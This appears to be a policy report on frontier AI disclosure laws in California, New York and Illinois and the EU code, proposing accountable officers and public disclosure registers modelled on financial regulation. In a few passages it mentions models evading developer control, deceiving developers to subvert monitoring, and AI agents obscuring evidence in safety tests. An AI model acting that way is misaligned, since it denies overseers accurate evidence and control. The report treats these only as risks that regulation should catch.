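# Accountable officers, public disclosure channels and self-certified compliance statements for frontier AI developers

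## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and who answers for it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required them to disclose how they deal with the gravest risks from those models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and in Europe several of the same companies have signed a code of practice with a comparable aim. The state laws depend heavily on disclosure. A large developer must write and publish its own safety rules, follow them, and tell the truth about them. It can still be hard for outsiders to know how far to rely on what a company publishes. Regulators of listed companies have long faced the same difficulty with financial reports, and some of their remedies might carry over to AI.

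### Three state laws with a common core

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a heavily amended final version on 27 March 2026. The third law, Illinois's SB 315, was signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The votes were 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

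Law firms disagree about how similar the laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) emphasises the differences and treats New York's law as another separate state standard. The first reading is closer on the content of the disclosures, since whole paragraphs of the three statutes match word for word, but the deadlines differ.

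All three laws define the developers they cover in the same way. A frontier developer is a person (in practice a company) that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

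The laws deal with a narrow class of very severe harms, so a biased hiring tool falls outside them however much damage it does. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

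The central document is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. A large developer must publish one on its website, implement it and comply with it. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the company treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The statute leaves the company to set the thresholds and choose the safeguards. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe them "in detail". All three texts require the developer to review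 the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. None of them stops a company from weakening its framework if it does so openly.

Every frontier developer must also publish a second document, a transparency report, before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basics such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to fulfil its framework for that model. A system card, the longer technical document many developers already publish at launch, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

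Developers must publish a transparency report only for models they deploy, and the statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company that uses a new model only in-house therefore does not have to publish one. But every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Critical safety incidents also go to the state in confidence. The laws recognise four kinds:

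- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

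Only the last of these can occur before any harm has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records laws. Legislators and the governor receive an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
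|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework (public) | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Transparency report (public) | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Internal-use summaries (confidential) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule that the state agrees to | As in New York |
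| Critical safety incidents (confidential) | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or a reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| Yearly aggregated incident report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Disclosure statement on identity and ownership | None | Every two years | Every year |

A large developer with a framework for California can also use it for Illinois, so the later start for Illinois's frameworks matters less than it seems.

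### The European code

The safety duties in the EU's AI Act apply to companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out one way of meeting them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other adequate means that it complies. Companies have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing it in August 2026.

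The Code's list of risks overlaps with the American one and adds harmful manipulation. Signatories report serious incidents to the European AI Office within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of model weights comes under the five-day rule even if nobody is injured, whereas in the three states it would not, on its own, be a critical safety incident.

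Signatories must also do more follow-up reporting than the state laws require. They owe an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports must include a root cause analysis. Under the state laws, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to. Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test a new model, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer. The state laws require only that a large developer describe its approach to outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

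### Who answers for a false statement

Each state law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their own frameworks. The statutes do not define "materially", but in disclosure law generally, a fact is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of the person the disclosure is meant to inform. The ban also covers statements outside the required documents, so a misleading blog post could breach it.

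There is an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. It does not protect a company that sincerely believed something no careful person would have believed, or one that made a plausible statement it knew to be wrong. Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid, because judgements about the risk of a new model are uncertain, and a company that risked a penalty for every honest estimate that later proved wrong would publish as little as it could. But applying the exception requires establishing what a corporation believed and why.

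The duties and the civil penalties fall on the company. None of the three statutes requires a named person at the company to sign a framework, a transparency report or an incident report. SB 53 requires that officers and directors be shown, at least once a quarter, the concerns that staff have raised through the company's anonymous internal process. New York and Illinois require companies to name contact persons, who receive the state's inquiries. The only signature required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the outside lead auditor's, in the yearly independent audit that begins in 2028. The auditor's report must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" for implementation. The drafters evidently expected companies to have such people, but no section requires a company to appoint them or makes them answerable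 for anything.

New York's amended Act repealed and replaced the 2025 article, but some accounts of the law describe provisions that are no longer in it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the amendments passed, lists a duty to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Levi and colleagues, writing after the amendments, still list a threshold of 100 casualties and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs.

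New York could restore a signature requirement by regulation. The Act created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, now called DIGIT, which may adopt rules, consider further reporting requirements and prescribe the form of the disclosure statement. Those powers seem to allow a certification line on the form, but they would be a much weaker basis for personal penalties against the signatory. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. National Law Review's guide to the new regime, *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that state guidance now sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. The guide's table of the main requirements shows no signature or attestation, but this is weak evidence that none is required, because such tables tend to omit details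 like a line on an online form.

### What outsiders cannot see

California's legislature justified SB 53 partly with a finding that not all developers' voluntary reporting was consistent and sufficient, and New York's legislature adopted almost the same wording. Mandatory publication addresses that problem, but it does much less to show whether a company followed the framework it published.

Suppose a company promises in its public framework to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before using it widely in-house. Information about whether the team ran the test, whether it used the final model or a weaker early version, and what managers did about a bad result belongs in the company's internal records. If the model stays in-house, the only required account of its risks is the confidential summary. If the company releases the model, the public gets a summary that the company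 wrote. The company may also redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

The ban on false statements helps only after someone discovers a false one. State attorneys general, who bring the civil actions, start from much the same documents, and employees are the most likely source of further evidence. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks and report a danger or a violation, but New York's amended article has no equivalent section. New York does have a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Such a review can expose a vague or weak framework, but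 the reviewers would need evidence from inside a company to establish that it followed its framework.

The laws also forbid false claims of compliance, but they do not require developers to make a general claim of compliance. The closest requirement is the transparency report's summary of steps taken under the framework, which covers one model at the time of its release. A company that ignored its framework for a year would breach its duty to comply with it, but could do so without making a false statement, and outsiders would have no compliance statement to check against the facts.

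The good-faith exception adds to the difficulty. Suppose the biology team skipped its test under deadline pressure, and the staff who wrote the system card, unaware of this, stated that the company had assessed the model under its framework. The statement is false, but whether the writers' belief in it was reasonable depends on whether they should have asked someone. No statute gives anyone the task of asking or of knowing the answer, and a company that leaves the task unassigned may even have a better defence than one that assigns it.

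Three devices, borrowed mainly from the regulation of listed companies, each address part of this problem. An accountable officer is a named senior person who must answer for a defined duty of the company, and so has a personal reason to find out what the biology team did before the company makes a statement. A disclosure channel is the place and procedure a company must use to publish required information. It would let readers establish what a company officially disclosed, when, and what it later changed, which is hard while each developer posts documents on its own website. A compliance statement is a periodic signed statement that the company has, or has not, met stated requirements. It would have the company make a claim about the whole year, which the state laws do not require. Under all three, the company still holds the underlying evidence.

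## The accountable officer

An accountable officer would be one senior person at a frontier developer whose job is to find out whether the company did what it promised in its framework. Several laws and proposals already describe a similar-sounding role, but in most of them the role is weaker. The phrase "responsible person" covers at least four jobs, and a company can fill one without filling the others.

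### Four roles that are easy to confuse

A contact person receives letters and calls from the authorities and passes them on. A manager in charge runs the work and can give orders to the staff who do it. A signatory personally vouches for a statement by signing it, as American chief executives do when they certify accounts. A person who can be punished faces a fine, a ban or some other personal sanction when the company breaks a rule. One individual may hold all four roles, but often different people hold them. For example, the signatory may be a lawyer who has never met the testing team, while the manager in charge signs nothing. An accountable officer has to be at least the manager in charge and face some consequence for doing the job badly.

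New York law currently requires large frontier developers to name only contact persons. Section 1428 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) bars these developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the names and details of a first, second and third contact, any of whom could be a junior lawyer. The first is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from DIGIT and other government bodies. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed but must leave out the contact information, so the public will probably not learn even the contacts' names. If a developer fails to file, or to correct false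 information, the company itself can be fined $1,000 a day, which over a full year is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the section covers.

The legislature had first passed a stronger requirement. In the 2025 text, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, every large developer needed a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of today's framework, and the protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". These managers could still have been hard to identify, because a developer could redact the published protocol to protect its employees' privacy. The state also could not have punished them under the Act, whose penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one applied to the developer. The amended article that replaced the original dropped the clause. All three state laws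 still require a framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure its implementation, but a company can meet that requirement by describing a committee.

Anthropic has twice proposed that the law require a named officer. Its 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have each developer's published framework identify "a primarily responsible corporate officer" for compliance and implementation. Separate clauses would require the company to confirm, before it deploys a model, that it has implemented the framework, and to certify its compliance on a public website. The proposal does not link the officer to this certification. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations after giving the company 30 days to correct them, but the proposal contains no penalty for the officer. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would make the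 officer "primarily accountable" for implementation and require an annual certification to a government agency, backed by civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The developer would still make the certification, and replacing "responsible" with "accountable" changes little as long as the officer faces no consequences.

The European Code of Practice goes into more detail about the division of work but does not require companies to name individuals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the relevant measure. Signatories must assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing how the company manages it, managing it (including the response to serious incidents), supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. They must spread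 these across the supervisory board or an equivalent body, the top executives and the operational teams, along with internal and external assurance providers where they exist. Doing this carefully would clarify who does what, but the measure assigns responsibilities to bodies and levels of management, so a board can hold one collectively without any member feeling personally responsible.

### The officers in developers' own frameworks

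Most developers' frameworks name a post or group that makes decisions about dangerous models. The table shows a selection from METR's December 2025 comparison. Some of these companies may be too small for the state laws to cover.

| Developer | Person or body | Task or power |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Chief Scientist, by delegation from the chief executive | Final authority on whether a product is safe and ready for customers |
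| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates" | Final decision on deployment; judging whether staff assessed the model in good faith |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Approving safeguards and the decision to launch |
| Meta | "A leadership team" | Approving release, or requiring more tests or safeguards |
| G42 | A board of three named posts in AI and technology risk, plus the general counsel | Overseeing frontier models and investigating possible non-compliance |
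| Naver | The board or its risk management committee | Final decision on risks that a working group raises |
| Magic | An unspecified member of staff | Reporting to the board every quarter on implementation |
| xAI | "Risk owners" | Mitigating the risks assigned to them |

Cohere's arrangement is the clearest because it gives the final decision to the holder of one post. Microsoft's is nearly as clear, but the right to delegate makes it uncertain who decided on any particular release. Magic's staff member must tell the board what is happening but need not have any power to change it.

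Anthropic has gone further than its own legislative proposals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer who is responsible for implementing the policy. The officer's duties are to:

- propose changes to the policy when needed;
- approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the risk assessments;
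- review major contracts for consistency with the policy;
- oversee implementation, including whether the work has sufficient resources;
- receive and deal with reports of possible non-compliance;
- decide how to interpret the policy where it is unclear.

The officer and the chief executive jointly give final approval to each of the company's periodic risk reports and make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. As a check on the officer, staff can report suspected violations to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and a report about the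 officer's own conduct must reach a board member.

This officer is a manager in charge and something like a signatory. The post has gone to people with standing in the company. In 2024 it passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer. The procedure for approving risk reports does not provide for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and the chief executive would probably usually prevail.

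The post has also outlasted some of the commitments it was meant to uphold. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces both the officer and a commitment to pause development to the first version of the policy in 2023. The company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the present policy, the strictest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Faithfully implementing the policy is therefore a different job for the officer now than it was in 2023.

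The policy is also voluntary. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described the scaling policy as its view of best practice, which can differ from legal requirements. A company's legal duty is to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law, so abolishing a post that exists only in a voluntary policy need not breach that duty.

OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the European Code, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its approach to severe risks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The company has also had a manager for this work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety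 scrutiny grows* (2025) describes a job advertisement for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution.

By August 2026 outsiders could not easily tell who was in charge of catastrophic risk at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had broken up its preparedness team and given areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) printed the company's statement that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both accounts could be largely true. Having several leaders report to one head may be a good structure, but outsiders had to piece it together from a newspaper report and a spokesperson's reply.

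### How British banks assign responsibility

British financial regulation has a much fuller version of the accountable officer role. In 2013, after the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures under their management by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and later came to cover insurers and most other financial firms.

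A firm may not let anyone act as a senior manager, such as chief executive, finance director or head of risk, until a regulator has approved that person for that function. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The firm must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit for the post, and the regulator can refuse approval, attach conditions or approve the person for a limited time.

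The firm submits a statement of responsibilities with the application, setting out the parts of its business that this person will be responsible for managing. The firm must update the statement when those responsibilities change significantly. The regulators also prescribe some responsibilities that a firm must allocate, such as responsibility for its policies against financial crime. Banks and larger firms of other kinds must also keep a responsibilities map, a single document that shows the reporting lines and who holds each responsibility. A supervisor can compare the statements with the map to find areas that nobody is responsible for, or that two managers each believe the other is responsible for.

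These papers matter most after something has gone wrong. To discipline a senior manager under the duty of responsibility, the regulator must show that the firm breached a requirement, that the manager was responsible for managing the relevant activity at the time, and that he or she did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The FCA considers what the manager knew or ought to have known, how carefully he or she delegated and supervised the work, and what was possible in the circumstances. A manager who fails in this duty can be fined, publicly censured or banned from the industry.

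The regulator now has to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Under the 2013 Act, once the regulator had shown a breach in a manager's area, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless he or she could show that the steps taken had been reasonable. Parliament replaced that rule in 2016, before the regulators had judged anyone by it. The statement of responsibilities still makes the regulator's task easier, since a manager can hardly argue that an area belonged to somebody else when the firm's own filing lists it as the manager's.

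The regime requires each firm to certify once a year that employees below the senior managers are fit for their jobs, if those jobs could do significant harm. The firm does not need a regulator's approval for these employees.

The evidence that the regime has improved conduct is thinner than its reputation suggests. In the PRA's own evaluation, published in December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. These firms were giving an opinion to their own supervisor, so the survey is better evidence that firms can tolerate the regime than that it prevents misconduct. The regime's effect is also hard to isolate, because every bank came under it on the same day, which left no comparable group of British banks outside it, and the authorities tightened the rules on bankers' bonuses at about the same time.

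Firms have complained mainly about procedure, especially slow approvals, and the reforms address those complaints. In July 2025 the Treasury set out to halve the burden on firms. It proposed to shorten the regulators' deadline for approvals from three months to two, let them drop prior approval for some posts, and take the annual certification of staff out of statute so that they could design lighter rules. The regulators also proposed changing the twelve-week rule, which lets someone cover an unexpected vacancy without approval, so that a firm would have to apply for approval within twelve weeks rather than obtain it. They planned to settle their own rule changes in 2026, while the Treasury's larger changes needed legislation. The proposals kept the duty of responsibility and left the burden of proof on the regulator.

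An AI version could not simply copy the rules, because British regulators write most of the requirements that senior managers answer for, whereas a frontier developer writes its own main standard, the framework. An officer who might be personally liable for a breach of the framework would have good reason to want a vaguer one. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who propose changes to the policy, though the board has to approve them. Any law that made an officer personally liable would therefore need to set minimum content that the company could not remove from its framework, and it would be wise to require that someone else approve changes.

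### Does naming an officer help?

The case for an accountable officer depends on four claims. The first is that without one, responsibility is spread so widely that nobody has to know whether the company kept its promises. The second is that a named officer has reason to find out, and the third is that the officer has the power to act on the answer. The fourth is that the burden of the role does not drive away the people best suited to it. If any of these claims is false at a particular company, naming an officer there may do nothing or may make matters worse.

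The frameworks give some support to the claim about diffuse responsibility. "Senior leadership" and "a leadership team" do not identify anyone a regulator could question about a missed test. Defenders of such arrangements can fairly reply that decisions about dangerous models benefit from several kinds of expertise, but a committee can keep that expertise if one member answers for a defined task. They can also fairly say that everyone at a founder-run company knows who makes the final decision, but knowing that the chief executive decides on launches does not settle who should have noticed that the biology team tested an early version of the model.

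An officer who may later have to explain a missed test has a motive to find out about it beforehand. That motive matters more because of the good-faith exception in the state laws, which may protect a company better when nobody had the job of checking. Once an officer has that job, the company's failure to ask looks much less reasonable.

A small example from Anthropic is consistent with this. Its page of changes to its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists lapses that the company found when it reviewed the policy's first year. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy. It judged the safety risk from these lapses to be minimal and concluded that it needed to improve how it tracked compliance. A company with no one in charge of the policy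 might never have done such a review. The example is still weak evidence, because Anthropic chose what to publish and the lapses were minor enough to do it little harm.

The main worry about the officer's motives is that liability encourages paperwork. An officer who expects to be judged on reasonable steps may spend more time recording meetings than asking hard questions, and may prefer to receive bad news in a form that is easy to defend. Holding officers liable for what they should have known removes the advantage of ignorance, but does little to reduce the incentive to document. A supervisor would have to look at what the officer changed as well as what the officer filed, and no state office has much experience doing this for AI yet.

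The most serious question is whether the officer has power. A company could give the title to a middle manager, keep the real decisions with the chief executive, and present the manager as responsible when something goes wrong. The company would then be less accountable than before, because the public and the regulator would have someone to blame who could not have prevented the failure. This scapegoat objection is strongest for safety staff, who often know enough to see a problem but seldom control the release date. It also applies to Anthropic's proposed clause, which doesn't specify the officer's rank or powers.

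The British regime partly solves this problem. Chief executives need approval and have responsibilities of their own, so they cannot escape accountability by naming a subordinate. A regulator that sees the reporting lines can refuse a candidate who is too junior. The law judges managers by what a person in their position could reasonably do, so a lack of power counts in their favour. The European Code adds useful requirements for AI developers. As Kodama and Chen summarise it, signatories must keep their risk staff independent, resource them adequately, and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. None of this protects an officer whose authority exists only on paper, so a law that attached personal penalties to the post without requiring real powers would probably be worse than no law.

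The last claim is that personal liability would make the post hard to fill. Few people understand both dangerous-capability testing and the management of a large company, and most of them could earn as much in a job without personal liability. The risks are also harder to predict than those of a bank, so a careful person might reasonably fear being judged in hindsight. But the reasonable-steps standard is meant to protect careful people, and British banks have continued to fill their senior posts under it. This is only moderately reassuring, because banks recruit from a far larger pool, and their experience does not show whether they could have filled those posts under the stricter rule that Parliament withdrew in 2016. If lawmakers want personal liability in AI, the British experience supports leaving the burden of proof with the regulator, at least at the start.

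### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer's head of safety finishes the biology tests, concludes that the safeguards are too weak and tells the chief executive, who releases the model anyway. If the law makes her answer for the company's compliance with its whole framework, it may punish the one person who objected. The British standard gives a better result. She could make sure the tests took place, report the results without softening them, take the matter to the board, and refuse to approve a transparency report that misdescribed it. The chief executive, unlike her, could have stopped the launch, so the regulator would turn to him and would have to show that going ahead was unreasonable.

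For this to work, the company has to separate the two duties beforehand, so that she answers for the assessment and he answers for the release. It would also help to require anyone who overrules the officer to give written reasons and send a copy to the board. This rule adds almost no work when the two agree. When they disagree, it moves responsibility to whoever overruled the officer and creates a record that an investigator can find.

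In another case, an officer resigns in November, a few weeks before she is due to sign a statement that the company complied with its framework throughout the year. She gives no reason. She may have found a better job or discovered something that made her unwilling to sign. Her successor arrives in December and signs in good faith, knowing only what colleagues have told him.

New York's present rules would do little here. Even if she had also been one of the company's three contacts, a new filing would give DIGIT only another name and telephone number, without explaining her departure. Under the stricter British regime, managers remain answerable for the period in which they held the post, so they can still be held responsible after resigning for a breach they should have prevented. Larger firms must also take reasonable steps to give a successor the information needed to do the job, often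 through a handover note. An AI law could adopt both rules and also require the departing officer to send the regulator a short confidential statement of any unresolved concerns about compliance. The chief executive should hold the responsibility while the post is vacant, because a company could otherwise leave it empty when nobody wants it.

A departing officer must also be free to speak. Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement clauses that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This promise helps, but it is voluntary, and some officers will stay silent for other reasons, such as loyalty or wanting to work in the industry again.

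The third case is the least like anything in banking. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write the code for a set of safety tests, run them, analyse the results and draft the system card. The work fills tens of thousands of pages, and no manager has read more than a summary written by an agent. One of the tests contains an error that makes the model being tested look safer than it is.

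It would be unreasonable to require the officer to read everything. A bank's senior managers do not read every message their traders send, and the law allows them to delegate if they choose suitable people, give clear instructions and supervise the work. But delegation to AI agents lacks several features of ordinary delegation. The officer cannot question the agents' motives as she could an employee's, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so one agent's review of another adds little. The agents may also have been evaluating a model much like themselves. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers across the industry carefully analyse the possibility that much of their key evidence is suspect once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be capable of deceiving people or obscuring the evidence.

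Reasonable steps in such a case might include assigning a human owner to each important test, having people rerun a random sample without using the agents' code, and keeping logs that the agents cannot alter. Anthropic plans a similar approach, keeping complete records of critical development work and having AI systems search them for problems, although that returns part of the checking to AI. An officer who took such steps and still missed the error should have a good defence, unlike one who relied on the summary because nobody had time to look further.

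The hardest case is when the checks are inadequate because nobody yet knows how to verify this kind of work at this scale. The reasonable-steps standard depends largely on what competent managers in an industry normally do, and this industry has little settled practice. A regulator could partly address this by issuing guidance on how much of the evidence people, rather than agents, must check. Until then, an officer who cannot tell whether the agents' tests are sound should not approve a document stating that the company has assessed the model, unless the document also discloses that doubt.

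## The public disclosure channel

Even a careful document approved by an accountable officer is of little use to outsiders if they cannot find it, tell when it was published, or compare it with the version it replaced. Frontier developers publish on their own websites, at addresses and in formats they choose. Listed companies must send important news through an official system, and the rules of these systems provide safeguards that a company website lacks.

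### Five properties of a channel

A complete disclosure channel has five properties:

- one known place where readers can look;
- a deadline that the company does not set for itself;
- release to everyone at the same moment;
- a permanent record in which every document keeps its date, so that a correction adds a document and overwrites nothing;
- a rule on when the company may delay or redact, and on who decides.

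Each property prevents one way a company could mislead people without saying anything false. If it has no deadline, it can hold back bad news until after a launch. If it can choose its audience, it can brief investors or friendly journalists first. If it controls the archive, it can replace an inconvenient promise with a weaker one.

| | Company's own website | Confidential filing with a regulator | Central public register |
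|---|---|---|---|
| One known place | A different place for each company | Yes, but only for officials | Yes |
| Deadline | Only if a law sets one | Usually | Yes |
| Release to everyone at once | Possible, but hard to check | No | Yes |
| Permanent dated record | The company can edit or delete pages | Yes, but closed | Yes |
| Delay and redaction | The company decides, within any legal limits | Little need for either | Needs a rule and someone to apply it |

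A developer's website can work reasonably well for a reader who follows one company closely. Its main weakness is that anyone who wants to know what the developer promised in the past depends on the developer's goodwill or on copies that volunteers saved. A confidential filing suits details that would be dangerous in public, but outsiders cannot see whether the regulator read it or acted on it. A central register does best on all five properties, but it does not make the documents more accurate. The American stock-market register, for example, publishes what companies submit without first checking the facts.

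### How listed companies publish

That register is EDGAR, a free, publicly searchable database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies report significant events there on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a Social Science Research Council policy brief (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), explains that companies must always report some events, such as a bankruptcy, but must report others only if they judge them material.

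A company that suffers a cyberattack must decide whether the incident is material. If it is, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires the company to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact, within four business days of that decision, according to *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*, a note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The company may not delay the decision unreasonably, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the company can postpone the filing only if the US Attorney General concludes that publishing at once would seriously endanger national security or the public, and tells the SEC so in writing.

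In Britain, Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the price of the company's securities. The company sends the announcement to a regulatory information service, an FCA-approved distributor that passes it to news and data services at the same time. The FCA keeps an archive, and the company must also keep the announcement on its website for at least five years. The company may not combine the announcement with marketing.

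A British company can decide for itself to delay publication if publishing immediately would probably harm its legitimate interests, the delay is unlikely to mislead the public, and the company can keep the information secret. It must tell the FCA about the delay once it has published, and it must publish as soon as possible if the information leaks.

The Australian exchange, ASX, has the strictest timetable. Under its Listing Rule 3.1, a company must tell the exchange immediately once it becomes aware of information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on the price or value of its securities. The company may not give the information to anyone else until ASX has confirmed its release to the market. A company can withhold information only while it remains confidential, a reasonable person would not expect its disclosure, and it falls into one of five categories,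 which include trade secrets, unfinished negotiations and material generated for internal management.

Each company on the exchange must also appoint a named contact person to handle communication with ASX about the listing rules, and that person must have passed a course on the rules. The definition of awareness matters more. A company is aware of something as soon as one of its officers has, or ought reasonably to have, come across it in the course of the job. Applied to AI, that definition would stop a developer from treating a bad test result as unknown just because the testing team had not reported it to an officer.

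The Attorney General's role in the American rule is the most useful of these models for delaying disclosure. If a frontier developer could postpone publication whenever its legitimate interests were at stake, it would count a planned launch as one of those interests.

### Material to investors, material to the public

All three systems depend on materiality and define it from the investor's point of view. Strauss and colleagues summarise the leading American cases as holding that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would view it as important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its magnitude.

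A hypothetical listed company has $400 billion in annual revenue and a division that develops frontier models. Before releasing a new model, the division finds that the model can guide a biology graduate through a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. It delays the release by six weeks to add safeguards, at a cost of $300 million, less than 0.1% of revenue. Its experts think there is still a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody gets round the safeguards and causes an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The lawyers estimate that such an outbreak would cost the company $50 billion.

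These invented figures show how much the expected loss can differ between shareholders and the public. Shareholders would lose $5 million a year, about a thousandth of one per cent of revenue, while the public would lose ten lives a year, from one finding about one model. Both calculations use the same probability, but the losses differ in size because the company would bear a small part of the harm.

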